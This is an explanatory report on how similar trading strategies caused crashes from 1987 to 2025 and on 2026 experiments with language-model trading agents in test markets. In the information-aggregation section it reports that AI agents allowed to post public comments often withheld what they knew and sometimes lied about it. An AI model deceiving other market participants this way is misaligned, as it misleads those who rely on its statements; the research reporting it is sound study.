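MacKenzie's evidence comes largely from interviews with traders, including LTCM's own partners, who may have preferred an explanation that spread the blame. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets offered a simpler explanation: LTCM's trades were spread around the world, but most were bets that investors would become more willing to hold risky or hard-to-sell assets. Such bets could have failed together even without imitators. Imitation better explains any losses on pairs like Royal Dutch and Shell, since both shares depended on the same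 income.

### August 2007: a crash inside a calm market

On August 7 and 8, 2007, the US stock market rose while some of the most consistently successful hedge funds suffered unprecedented losses. These were quantitative equity funds, which use statistical models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short. Because the two sides are about equal in value, moves in the whole market should hardly affect the funds. The following week, the press reported that they had lost between 5% and 30% for the month.

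The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type, using actual share prices. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better:

w_i = −(R_i − R_m) / N

Here w_i is the amount of share i to hold, and a negative amount means a short position. R_i is the share's return on the previous day, and R_m is the average return of all N shares.

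Suppose four shares returned 3%, 1%, −1% and −3%. The strategy shorts the first two and buys the last two, with three quarters of the money on each side in the more extreme share. If the first share then falls 1%, the fourth rises 1% and the others do not move, the strategy earns 1.5%. But if a large fund with similar positions has to close them, it buys the first share and sells the fourth. This may push the first share up 1% and the fourth down 1%, and the strategy then loses 1.5%. A sudden loss on the simulated strategy is therefore a sign that someone is closing similar positions.

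| Date in August 2007 | Return without heavy borrowing | Return with 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 8:1 leverage, a fund with $25 of its own money holds $100 of shares and has shorted another $100. Khandani and Lo did not know how much funds actually borrowed, so they estimated it from the strategy's falling profits. Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 but 0.15% in 2006, as more money was invested in the same opportunities. To offer investors the same return as in 1998, a fund in 2006 needed positions almost four times as large for each dollar of its own.

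A fund with $100 on Monday evening would have had about $75 by Thursday evening. If it had kept its leverage at 8:1, Friday's rebound would have brought it back to about $93. If it had halved its positions before Friday to reduce its risk, it would have recovered only to about $84.

Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such move should essentially never happen. The most likely explanation is that the models behind such figures left out the effect of many funds selling together.

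Khandani and Lo suggest that a firm with losses on mortgage investments raised cash by quickly closing a large portfolio of shares, which were easier to sell. Other funds with similar holdings then lost money and reduced their own positions. The funds had similar holdings because they had searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, such as a tendency for cheap shares to do well. Many also managed risk with software from the same few companies. AI forecasters trained on much the same text could likewise become alike.

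The losses stopped on Friday, either because the funds had finished selling or because new investors saw bargains and bought. The quick rebound suggests that the fall had little to do with the value of the shares. Khandani and Lo stress that their evidence is indirect and their explanation tentative.

In a follow-up also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) revised the timing. They found that funds had been reducing their positions throughout July, and their simulations point to a short burst of selling on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of August 6. From August 8, firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew some of their money, which would have made everyone else's orders move prices more. The disruption also lasted longer than the rebound suggests, since they found signs of it until the end of 2007.

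LTCM's troubles in 1998 had almost no effect on the simulated strategy. By 2007 there were many more quantitative equity funds, probably with more borrowed money, and more firms ran them alongside other investments. Losses on mortgages could therefore spread to shares unrelated to housing.

### How one round of forced selling leads to the next

The three crises followed a similar pattern. Funds with overlapping positions took a first loss, which pushed them past a limit on how much they could hold. They sold, which moved the price and pushed them past the limit again. The limits came mainly from borrowing in 1998 and 2007, and from the formula itself in 1987.

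Suppose a fund holds $10 million of an asset, using $2 million of its own money and $8 million borrowed. Its lender lets it hold at most five times its own money. If the price falls 2%, the fund has $9.8 million of the asset and $1.8 million of its own money. It can now hold only $9 million, so it must sell $800,000. If each $1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.1%, the sale lowers it by only 0.08%.

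If ten such funds hold the same asset, they must sell $8 million between them, and the price falls another 0.8%. They lose $720,000 on the $90 million they still hold, which forces them to sell another $2.9 million.

Let A be the total value of the funds' shared holdings, L the ratio of assets to own money, and k the fractional fall in price caused by each dollar of sales. A price fall of x forces the funds to sell (L − 1)Ax, which lowers the price by a further

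k(L − 1)Ax

With 10 funds, the second fall is 0.4 times as large as the first. With 20 it is 0.8 times as large, and with 25 the two falls are equal. The table follows the rounds until they die out. It assumes that funds sell just before their own orders lower the price, so it slightly understates their losses.

| Funds holding the asset | First forced sale | Total fall in price | Share of the funds' own money lost |
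|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.8 million | 2.1% | 10% |
| 10 | $8 million | 3.2% | 15% |
| 20 | $16 million | 6.5% | 29% |

With the same borrowing, a fund loses almost three times as much when 19 other funds hold the same positions. A risk manager who knows only about their own fund would expect the smaller loss in the first row.

### Could anyone see the overlap beforehand?

Investigators learned how much money was under portfolio insurance only after the 1987 crash. A former staff member of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recalls the discovery in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. The task force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity". Each fund had assumed it could sell easily, because sales of that size had been easy when others were not selling too.

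LTCM borrowed from about 75 firms, using bonds as collateral, and had private derivatives contracts with about 50. Each firm could see its own dealings with the fund, but LTCM's financial statements did not show where its risks were concentrated. Even if LTCM had disclosed everything, its lenders would not have known how many other firms held the same trades. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a later review of regulators' performance, found that regulators still focused on individual firms and markets and neglected the links between them.

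By 2007, one hedge-fund database showed more than $160 billion in the types of fund most affected, so the growth of these strategies was visible. But Khandani and Lo note that few people realized how crowded the strategies had become. The size of an industry does not show whether its members own the same shares or would have to sell them at the same time.

Traders inside the market often knew more, but their knowledge could make things worse. Rumors about LTCM's trades encouraged others to copy them, and traders who foresaw the portfolio insurers' sales in 1987 sold before them. Economists have suggested that a fund could instead announce a large sale in advance, so that buyers would know it needed cash and had no bad news about the asset. This is more likely to work when everyone hears the announcement at the same time and enough buyers have money to spare.

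### What full collateral changes

When both sides of an event contract pay their full stake at the start, a change in price doesn't force anyone to trade. Someone who buys "yes" at 78 cents can't lose more than 78 cents, so they don't need to put up more money if the price drops to 50 cents. In the formula above, L is 1 and forced sales are zero. Similar AI agents can still keep the contract's price wrong, but their mistake won't trigger margin calls that lead to a crash.

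Full collateral also makes a wrong price harder to correct, because informed traders cannot borrow to bet against it. The main risk from similar AI agents in event contracts is therefore inaccurate prices. Sudden crashes are a greater concern in markets where traders borrow, such as futures and shares bought on credit.

Even full collateral does not remove all forced selling. Portfolio insurers sold because a formula required it, even when no lender was asking for money. An AI agent instructed to sell any contract that falls by ten cents would do the same, and thousands of such agents could push the price down in steps. A market maker could also lose borrowed money elsewhere and stop quoting prices on event contracts, so other traders' orders would move prices more.

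In markets with borrowing, this kind of crash depends more on whether AI agents hold the same assets than on whether they make the same forecasting errors. The funds caught in August 2007 could have been caught even if they were right about the shares they held. Two AI agents might disagree about most companies and still have to sell at the same time if they own the same few shares and have similar loss limits. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* compares AI wealth managers with the funds of 1987 and 2007, but notes that the sellers would now be retail clients instead of a few institutions with borrowed money.

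A wrong price for an event contract could also start forced selling in another market. If many customers of the investing app Public had similar rules tied to Kalshi's odds, a wrong price on a small contract could trigger sales of other assets. Investors who had bought those assets with borrowed money might then have to sell too.

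## What happened when trading programs reacted to each other and to false news?

The funds that sold together in 1987, 1998 and 2007 did so over days or weeks. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% in under five minutes and soon recovered, with no news to explain either move. Much of the trading came from programs responding to each other's orders. On other occasions, traders who believed the same false report have moved prices, which is closer to what might happen if thousands of AI forecasters read the same article.

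### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m., with shares already falling that day, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls in the shares it owned. The official account is a joint report by staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues added detail in *The Flash Crash*, using records of every E-mini trade to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded.

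The program tried to sell an amount equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This makes sense if high volume means that many investors want to buy, but programs that buy and resell within seconds also add to volume. If 10,000 contracts trade in a minute, the program tries to sell 900. If other programs then pass contracts back and forth until 50,000 trade in a minute, it tries to sell 4,500, even though no new investor has arrived. According to the staff report, the sale took 19 minutes, while the fund had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts.

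| Time (p.m.) | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | Fewer than 50,000 contracts of buy orders remained, down from about 100,000 that morning |
| 2:32 | The mutual fund's program started selling |
| 2:40 | About 15,000 contracts of buy orders remained |
| 2:41–2:45 | The price fell by about 5% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remained, and the exchange paused trading for five seconds |
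| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price soon began to rise |
| 3:08 | The price was nearly back to its level before the drop |

Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 of the accounts as high-frequency traders, which had done about a third of all E-mini trading over the previous three days. These traders bought some of what the fund was selling, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. Between 2:32 and the pause, longer-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought.

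As the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had built up earlier, the price fell further. They then passed contracts among themselves. According to the staff report, in 14 seconds just before the pause they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

These programs kept using their usual methods and did not malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders' holdings moved with prices in much the same way during the fall as on the three days before. On those earlier days, fast traders tended to take the last orders at a given price just before it changed. They made 58% of the immediate purchases among the final 100 contracts before the price rose a step, compared with 34% of all immediate purchases. This habit can speed up a fall when sellers greatly outnumber buyers, though it does little harm in a calm market.

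### Why buyers disappeared

*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official about the investigation, gives the counts of buy orders. Orders within 0.1% of the current price had stayed steady for most of the day, so anyone who watched only those would have seen little wrong. The decline was in orders further from the current price, which matter when someone sells a large amount quickly.

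Berman's colleagues interviewed the firms that had stopped trading. Many had hit their own limits on positions or losses. Others did not know whether prices were really falling that fast or their data was faulty. They couldn't trade safely on faulty data, and didn't necessarily want to trade if the prices were real. Fast-moving prices set off similar precautions at many of the firms, although they had not agreed to stop trading and did not share a forecast.

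As in 1987, arbitrage traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap futures and selling shares. After 2:45, while the E-mini was recovering, there were hardly any buyers for some shares. Many of the sell orders were stop-loss orders from small investors, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. Procter & Gamble was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman was struck that nobody in the whole market put up $25 million to buy the company's shares at a 23% discount, since they rose more than 25% in the next five minutes.

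Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) recount in *The Flash Crash* that Accenture shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The one-cent trades came from stub quotes, which are placeholder offers that market makers posted far from the real price and never expected anyone to use. According to the staff report, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

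### The dispute over causes

The staff report blamed the mutual fund's order, combined with a market that was already volatile and short of buyers. Press reports named the fund company as Waddell & Reed. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, head of the market-data company Nanex, called the fund's program a red herring.

By the time of the pause, however, the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts, roughly the whole gap between what longer-term investors sold and what they bought. This is good evidence that the order mattered, though it can't show what other investors would have done without it. The official staff report is also not independent of the main academic study, by Kirilenko and three colleagues. The report drew on an early version of the study, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

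Menkveld (2017) emphasizes the links between markets. Arbitrage traders normally buy from a large seller in one market and resell to buyers in others. If they stop, the seller can reach only local buyers, and the price can drop sharply. Menkveld and Bart Yueshen's article, also called *The Flash Crash*, describes its evidence for such a breakdown as suggestive. Their explanation adds to the official one, since a large sell order lowers the price more when arbitrage is weak.

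Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao's software kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini order book and moved them with the price, so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. The complaint alleged that the software ran for more than two hours before the crash and put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the price. The CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and had admitted the complaint's allegations, including manipulating the price on May 6.

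The plea does not establish how much of the fall Sarao caused. At that day's prices, $200 million was about 3,700 contracts, or 5% of the mutual fund's order. Aldrich and colleagues, writing before the plea, found that sell orders so far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices, and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. But they could not rule out that some programs treated those orders as a warning and stopped buying. In that case, one person's false signal would have worked because many programs responded to it in the same way.

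It is also unclear what ended the crash. The staff report credited the five-second pause, which gave buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public data on trades in a fund tracking the S&P 500 began to lag as the crash started. Once the lag reached 90 seconds, the late trades were labelled as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. If traders had mistaken old prices for current ones, the label might have reassured them. But most of the firms that Berman's colleagues interviewed got their data directly from the exchanges and said the delays had not really affected their trading.

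Stress and heavy message traffic do not seem to be enough to cause a crash. On August 9, 2011, the exchange handled more messages than on any previous day, and afternoon E-mini prices followed a path similar to that of the 2010 flash crash, but without the plunge and rebound. In simulations, Aldrich and colleagues found that the chance of a flash crash depended on the ratio of fast traders to investors who trade on a company's value. It would therefore matter whether AI forecasters add to the number of these investors or drive them away.

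### October 15, 2014: a swing without an obvious trigger

US government bonds, known as Treasuries, trade in one of the most liquid markets in the world. On October 15, 2014, the yield on the 10-year Treasury moved within a range of 37 basis points (0.37 percentage points) but closed only 6 basis points below its opening level, according to a summary of the official report by the law firm Proskauer. The strangest move came between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., when the yield fell and rebounded by about 16 basis points. That means the bond's price rose roughly 1.4%, then fell by a similar amount.

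Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but there was no comparable news at 9:33. Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015) notes that yields had moved more within a day only three times since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement. The five agencies that investigated, including the CFTC and the SEC, found no single cause.

Two of the findings resemble the Flash Crash. For about six minutes, banks made few or no offers to sell. High-frequency firms kept trading, but the same firm was often both buyer and seller in a trade. This can happen when a firm runs several programs that do not coordinate. Such trades add to volume without bringing in a new buyer or seller, so the market looks busier than it is.

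In 2010 investigators could start with the mutual fund's order, but in 2014 they had no such order, and after nine months they could still describe only the conditions in which the swing took place. A sudden move produced by many AI agents, each making a modest trade, might be as hard to explain.

### Knight Capital: one firm's faulty software

Automated trading can also cause large losses when only one firm makes a mistake. On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital received 212 small orders from retail customers. According to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, a known coding defect prevented its order-routing software from recognizing when orders had been filled, so the software kept sending more. In 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

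By the time Knight stopped the software, it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. Knight lost over $460 million, or about 7% of the combined positions, according to an SEC order. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for inadequate safeguards.

Other firms' programs did not have the defect, so they could trade against Knight's. The mistake moved the prices of some shares, but Knight bore most of the loss, and switching off one system ended it. If thousands of customers' agents had misread the same information, fewer traders would have been ready to take the other side, and no single broker could have stopped all the agents. A test for similarity should therefore check whether unconnected accounts made the same error, because one firm alone can cause a large loss or a burst of automated orders.

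### When many traders believed the same false report

Many traders misread the same news at once even before language models existed. In August 2000, a fake press release about Emulex, a maker of computer-networking equipment, claimed that its chief executive had resigned and that it would have to restate its profits. Financial news services repeated the story, and the company lost $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). After Nasdaq halted trading and Emulex denied the story, the shares regained most of the loss the same day.

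On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell by about 140 points, or 1%, within roughly three minutes. The AP and the White House quickly said the report was false, and prices returned to about their earlier level within a few more minutes. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, lists the episode as a flash crash, but unlike in the 2010 crash, the fall and the recovery both had obvious causes.

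Many commentators blamed programs that scan news for alarming words. These programs probably contributed, since the fall was so fast, but human traders saw the message too. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the fall each group caused.

A false headline had a much larger effect on April 7, 2025, when markets were falling because of new US tariffs. An interviewer had asked White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause in the tariffs, and Hassett had given a noncommittal answer. Shortly after 10 a.m., social media accounts posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. CNBC showed the claim on screen, and Reuters repeated it from CNBC.

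The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7% that morning, was briefly up 3.4%. Its companies gained more than $2 trillion in value in about ten minutes. The White House then called the report fake news, and most of the gain disappeared within about half an hour. The index closed 0.2% lower.

Buying on that headline may have been reasonable. Two days later Trump announced a real 90-day pause on most of the new tariffs, though not those on China, and the index rose 9.5%. A trader who thought the headline had a 50% chance of being true, and that a true report would lift shares by 9%, would have been willing to buy until the index had risen about 4.5%.

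The danger was counting one rumor several times. Suppose a trader first thinks a pause is 20% likely, and considers a report four times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 50%. Three independent reports would raise it to 94%, which would justify a price rise of about 8.5%. But the posts, the television banner and the Reuters story all came from one false claim, so together they provided about as much evidence as one report. AI forecasters that gather articles by web search could all make the same error at once.

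Prices recovered faster in 2013 partly because the claim was easier to check. Reporters at the White House could see that there had been no explosion. In the other case, nobody outside the administration could be sure what the president was considering, so traders had to wait for a denial. Many event contracts also depend on private intentions, such as whether a leader will resign or a company will accept a takeover offer.

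### Has this happened with AI agents?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of agents built on language models moving a market. AI agents do trade real money. Wang and Saxena write that the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September. But their evidence that such agents could crash a market comes from controlled tests and simulations.

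The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that AI agents have had no effect, because trading records do not show which orders came from language models. Even in 2010, the SEC took three months to collect and analyze order data from the stock exchanges, and it relied on interviews to learn why firms had stopped trading. Investigators of an AI incident would also need to know what each agent had read and what its model had concluded. They would probably do this only after a large price move, so smaller distortions could easily go unnoticed.

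### How AI forecasters compare with these programs

A language model that takes ten seconds to reach a decision could not have joined in the fastest trading of the Flash Crash, when high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in the time it would need for about one decision. But the whole plunge lasted about four and a half minutes, long enough for 27 decisions, and the response to the tariff headline lasted longer. AI agents are therefore fast enough to join a rush caused by news. They may be too slow to benefit from a five-second pause, which could end before the model had processed the latest prices.

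AI forecasters could also help in ways that the programs of 2010 could not. A high-frequency trader tries to finish the day holding almost nothing and does not need a view on what Procter & Gamble is worth. An AI forecaster with such a view could have recognized that a 23% discount with no bad news was probably a bargain. But to help, it would need its owner's permission to buy during a crash. Many human traders saw the same discount and stayed out because they did not trust their data, and a cautious developer might program an agent to do the same.

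The most promising difference is that a language model, unlike a program that counts alarming words, can consider who posted a claim and whether a second outlet checked it. Wang and Saxena tested whether GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash would be this cautious when managing a stock position. All three sold everything after one fake headline, and did the same after the fake Emulex press release. Having this ability therefore does not guarantee that a model will use it, though OpenAI and Google now have stronger models, which might do better.

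Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents. None described both tracking where a claim came from and checking it against other sources before trading. None had a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond.

Developers could add both, but checking takes time, and a trader who waits gets a worse price when the news is true. On April 7, 2025, an agent that waited for the White House to comment would have avoided buying near the top. On April 9, when the tariff pause was real, the same agent could have missed much of the day's gain by waiting.

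## What happens in test markets filled with AI traders?

Nobody has documented AI agents moving a real market, so the closest evidence comes from test markets, where researchers set an asset's true value and decide what each agent knows. In three experiments from 2026, groups of AI agents priced assets accurately under some conditions and very badly under others. When agents interpreted a situation the same way, they brought the price close to the asset's true value if they were right and pushed it far away if they were wrong.

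### Can agents work out what the others know?

Begin and colleagues had ten copies of one model trade on trivia questions, but every copy had the same knowledge, so the market had little to pool. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) gave each agent information that others lacked. Three agents traded a contract that paid 1 if a fictional company met a profit target, and nothing otherwise. The payout depended on three facts, such as whether sales in one country had passed a million, and each was equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The agents took turns trading with an automated market maker that used the logarithmic market scoring rule with b = 100. They could see earlier trades, and together they always had enough information to work out the payout.

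Galanis set four puzzles:

- Easy: each agent knew one fact, and the contract paid if at least two were "yes". All three were.
- Medium: each agent knew one fact, and the contract paid only if all three were "yes". The last agent's fact was "no".
- Hard: the rule was the same as in the medium puzzle, but all three facts were "yes".
- Very hard: each agent knew two of the three facts, and the contract paid only if exactly two were "yes". All three were, so it was worthless.

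In the hard puzzle, the first agent knows that one fact is "yes" and that the other two have a 25% chance of both being "yes", so it should move the price to 0.25. It would have moved the price to zero if its fact had been "no", so the second agent can infer that the first fact is "yes" and raise the price to 0.50. By the same reasoning, the third agent can raise it to 1.

The very hard puzzle requires an agent to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first agent knows facts B and C, the second knows A and C, and the third knows A and B. The first two agents each see two "yes" facts and should put the price at 0.50. The third agent can then infer C. If B and C were both "no", the first agent would have moved the price to zero. If only C were "no", the second agent would have noticed that this did not happen, concluded that B was "yes", and raised the price to 1. The price stayed at 0.50,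 so C must be "yes", and the contract is worth nothing.

The table compares 1,772 markets from January 2026 with 576 from April. The January markets used eight models, most of them small or older, while the April markets used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A market counts as right if its final price was within 0.10 of the true value, and as confidently wrong if the price was within 0.10 of the opposite value.

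| Puzzle | Right, January | Right, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69% | 81% | 6% | 0% |
| Medium | 69% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hard | 44% | 51% | 26% | 19% |
| Very hard | 19% | 17% | 30% | 10% |

The perfect score on the medium puzzle is weaker evidence of information aggregation than success on the easy or hard puzzle, because the last agent's "no" settles the question and that agent does not need to learn anything from the price. On the hard puzzle, even the April models succeeded only about half the time.

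On the very hard puzzle, the main change with stronger models was that more markets ended undecided and fewer ended confidently wrong. The price ended near 0.50 in 66% of the April markets, compared with 38% in January. A price near 0.50 is safer to trade on than a confident mistake, but it doesn't indicate the answer. The puzzle is a version of a well-known riddle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own. The January models could describe the riddle when Galanis asked, but none seemed to recognize it while trading.

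Among the January teams, those with higher scores on an index of general ability had lower average errors. Almost all of this improvement came from avoiding disastrous prices, and the typical market was no more accurate. Letting agents post public comments did not help either, though honest comments would have been enough to solve every puzzle. Agents often withheld their information and sometimes lied about it.

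Most of these markets had teams of three copies of one model (eight of the 12 teams in January and three of the four in April). Teams that mixed different models had somewhat smaller errors in the worst markets but not in typical ones. The experiment can't show whether copies pool information less well than different models do, because January had only four mixed teams and each model always traded in the same position.

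Another weakness is that Galanis tested each puzzle with only one set of facts, so a team that leaned towards "yes" could look skilled just because "yes" was the right answer. The weakest January teams ended at an average price of about 0.75 on both the hard puzzle, where the right answer was 1, and the very hard one, where it was 0, so their apparent success on the hard puzzle was probably luck.

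*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) also found that AI agents fell short in a simpler kind of market, where buyers and sellers post offers to each other. Prices settled at the level that balances supply and demand less reliably with AI agents than with human traders, and results varied widely between model families.

### Which models produce bubbles?

An event contract eventually pays a fixed amount, so traders can't make a wrong forecast come true by believing it. Share prices, however, depend partly on what investors expect others to pay later. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in a market where prices also depend partly on such expectations, copied from a 2008 experiment with people.

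Six agents each advised an imaginary pension fund by forecasting a share's price for 50 periods. The share paid an average dividend of 3 per period, and a bank account paid 5% interest. The share was therefore worth 3/0.05, or 60. Agents knew both numbers but not how the market set the price, which was

price now = (average forecast for next period + 3) / 1.05

The price is 60 if every agent forecasts 60, and 98.1 if every agent forecasts 100. Agents earned points for forecasting close to the actual price, so in the second case each would earn 1,204 of a possible 1,300 points even though their forecast was far above the share's true value. The formula pulls the price slightly towards 60 each period, but agents who expect a rising price to keep rising can easily overcome this.

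Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the true value, for at least three periods. They ran 6 to 20 markets for each of 15 models, with six copies of the model in each market.

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Bubble in every run | o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B |
| Bubble in 40% of runs | Qwen3-32B |
| No bubble, price at or very near 60 | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini |
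| No bubble, but mostly biased forecasts | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMO-Instruct, two small versions of DeepSeek R1 |

In the worst bubbles, the price approached 1,000, the highest forecast the experiment allowed. People had produced bubbles in five of the six original sessions.

Bubbles were most common among models of moderate ability. The weakest models did not extrapolate strongly enough to start one, and most of the strongest worked out that the share was worth 60. Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, formed a bubble in all 20 runs when it reasoned at length before answering, because the reasoning helped it spot a trend that its own copies were creating. It formed none in the 40 runs where the researchers switched that reasoning off.

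Some models may have recognized the experiment. When the researchers showed them the instructions, o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could identify the original study. During the test, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes cited the price formula, which the researchers had not given it. o3 still produced bubbles, but Gemini's perfect record may be partly due to memory of the study.

Agents in this market only made forecasts, and a formula turned those into prices. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), agents placed buy and sell orders in an auction for a share worth 14. Most of the markets contained 20 copies of one model. Bubbles formed in these auction markets too. The agents' orders also followed their stated beliefs more closely than human investors' orders usually do, so a mistaken belief would affect the price more directly.

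Ouyang and Sui found that instructions written to suppress particular biases made bubbles much smaller, while instructions to strengthen those biases made bubbles larger. A broker that gives all its customers' agents the same instructions could therefore make them trade more alike, even if the customers choose different models. This could shrink or enlarge bubbles, depending on the instructions.

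### Shared and individual forecasting errors

Saxena and colleagues also measured how far the agents in a market made the same mistakes. Let p be the actual price in a period, p_h the forecast of agent h, and m the average forecast. Across the agents,

average of (p_h − p)² = average of (p_h − m)² + (m − p)²

The first term on the right, the dispersion error, is the variance of the forecasts. The second, the common error, is the squared error of the average forecast. If three agents forecast 90, 100 and 110 and the price turns out to be 80, their average squared error is about 467. The dispersion error is about 67, and the common error is 400, or about 86% of the total.

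For every model that formed bubbles except o3-mini, most of the error was usually common to all copies of the model. For the models that didn't form bubbles, most of the error came from differences between copies, and the errors were thousands of times smaller.

Copies of the same model still disagreed with each other, with some dispersion error for every model except Gemini 3 Flash. But these differences had little effect on the outcome. For every model except Qwen3-32B, either all the runs produced a bubble or none did. An observer who saw copies making different forecasts could wrongly conclude that the market was diverse enough to be safe.

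The common error also leaves out the most serious mistake in a bubble, because it compares forecasts with the market price rather than the share's true value. If all six agents forecast 100, the price is 98.1 and the common error is only 3.6, even though the share is overpriced by 38. When forecasts help to set a price, their accuracy is weak evidence that the price is right.

### Does mixing models make the market safer?

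Mixing models made the market less predictable. Saxena and colleagues built a market with six different models, of which only Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think formed bubbles by themselves. Bubbles appeared in 26 of 50 runs. In six of those runs, the large price swings came only in the second half, after 25 relatively calm periods.

This happened partly because agents adapted to the others around them. The researchers placed one copy of Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models first forecast 60, earned little because the price was rising, and switched to following the trend. This was sensible, since the experiment rewarded them for predicting the price and one agent could not bring it down.

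GPT-5 Mini switched cautiously, and bubbles took longer to form than in a market of six Qwen agents. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned 536 points per period, compared with GPT-5 Mini's 320, but its markets had sharper bubbles. The two models had looked equally safe in markets filled with their own copies, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the difference.

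This is limited evidence against diversity, because Saxena and colleagues tested only one six-model mix of models that form bubbles and models that don't. That mix had fewer bubbles than a market of Qwen3-14B alone and more than a market of Gemini 3 Flash alone. A mixed market could still be the better choice for someone who doesn't know in advance which model forms the fewest bubbles.

### A limit that more traders can't remove

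A forecaster's mistakes are easier to study than a trader's, because a trade reflects an opinion about value along with other things, such as recent trends or how much cash is left. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separated these by splitting each trade into two parts:

a = λG + r

Here a is the amount an agent buys, with sales counted as negative, and G is the asset's true value minus its current price. The corrective part, λG, pushes the price towards the true value, and λ measures how strongly the agent responds to the gap. The residual, r, is the rest of a. If an asset worth $120 trades at $100 and λ is 1.2, the corrective part is a purchase of 24 shares. An agent that buys 30 shares has a residual of 6.

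Suppose there are N agents whose residuals have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another. The variance of their average residual is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

This is the earlier formula for the error of an average forecast, rearranged and applied to trades. The term ρσ² remains no matter how many agents join, and Ross and colleagues call it the risk floor.

To estimate the floor, the researchers showed seven models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analyst opinions. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, then fitted a line to estimate how the model responded to the price gap. The residual was whatever the line didn't explain. A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.48 between the models' residuals, so even a very large number of such traders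 would be worth only about 2.1 independent ones.

Residual trades can be well reasoned, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the line accounts for the price gap but not for the analyst opinions, so two models that both respond sensibly to a good analyst will have correlated residuals. The floor therefore measures how much similar trading remains after allowing for the price gap, and only some of that trading is harmful.

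### Do better models trade more alike?

Ross and colleagues then compared the models two at a time, in 21 pairs. Pairs with higher average ability had more closely correlated residuals. This held whether ability was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by ratings based on people's votes between models' answers. Both results look strong by the usual standard, with t-statistics of 4.9 and 3.9. A value of about 2 normally counts as significant.

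The 21 pairs are not independent, however, because each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can shift more than a quarter of the data. A fairer test would shuffle the ability scores among the seven models and count how many of the 5,040 possible arrangements gave an equally strong relationship. Scattered answers from the weaker models may also have lowered their correlations, as in the comparison by Begin and colleagues.

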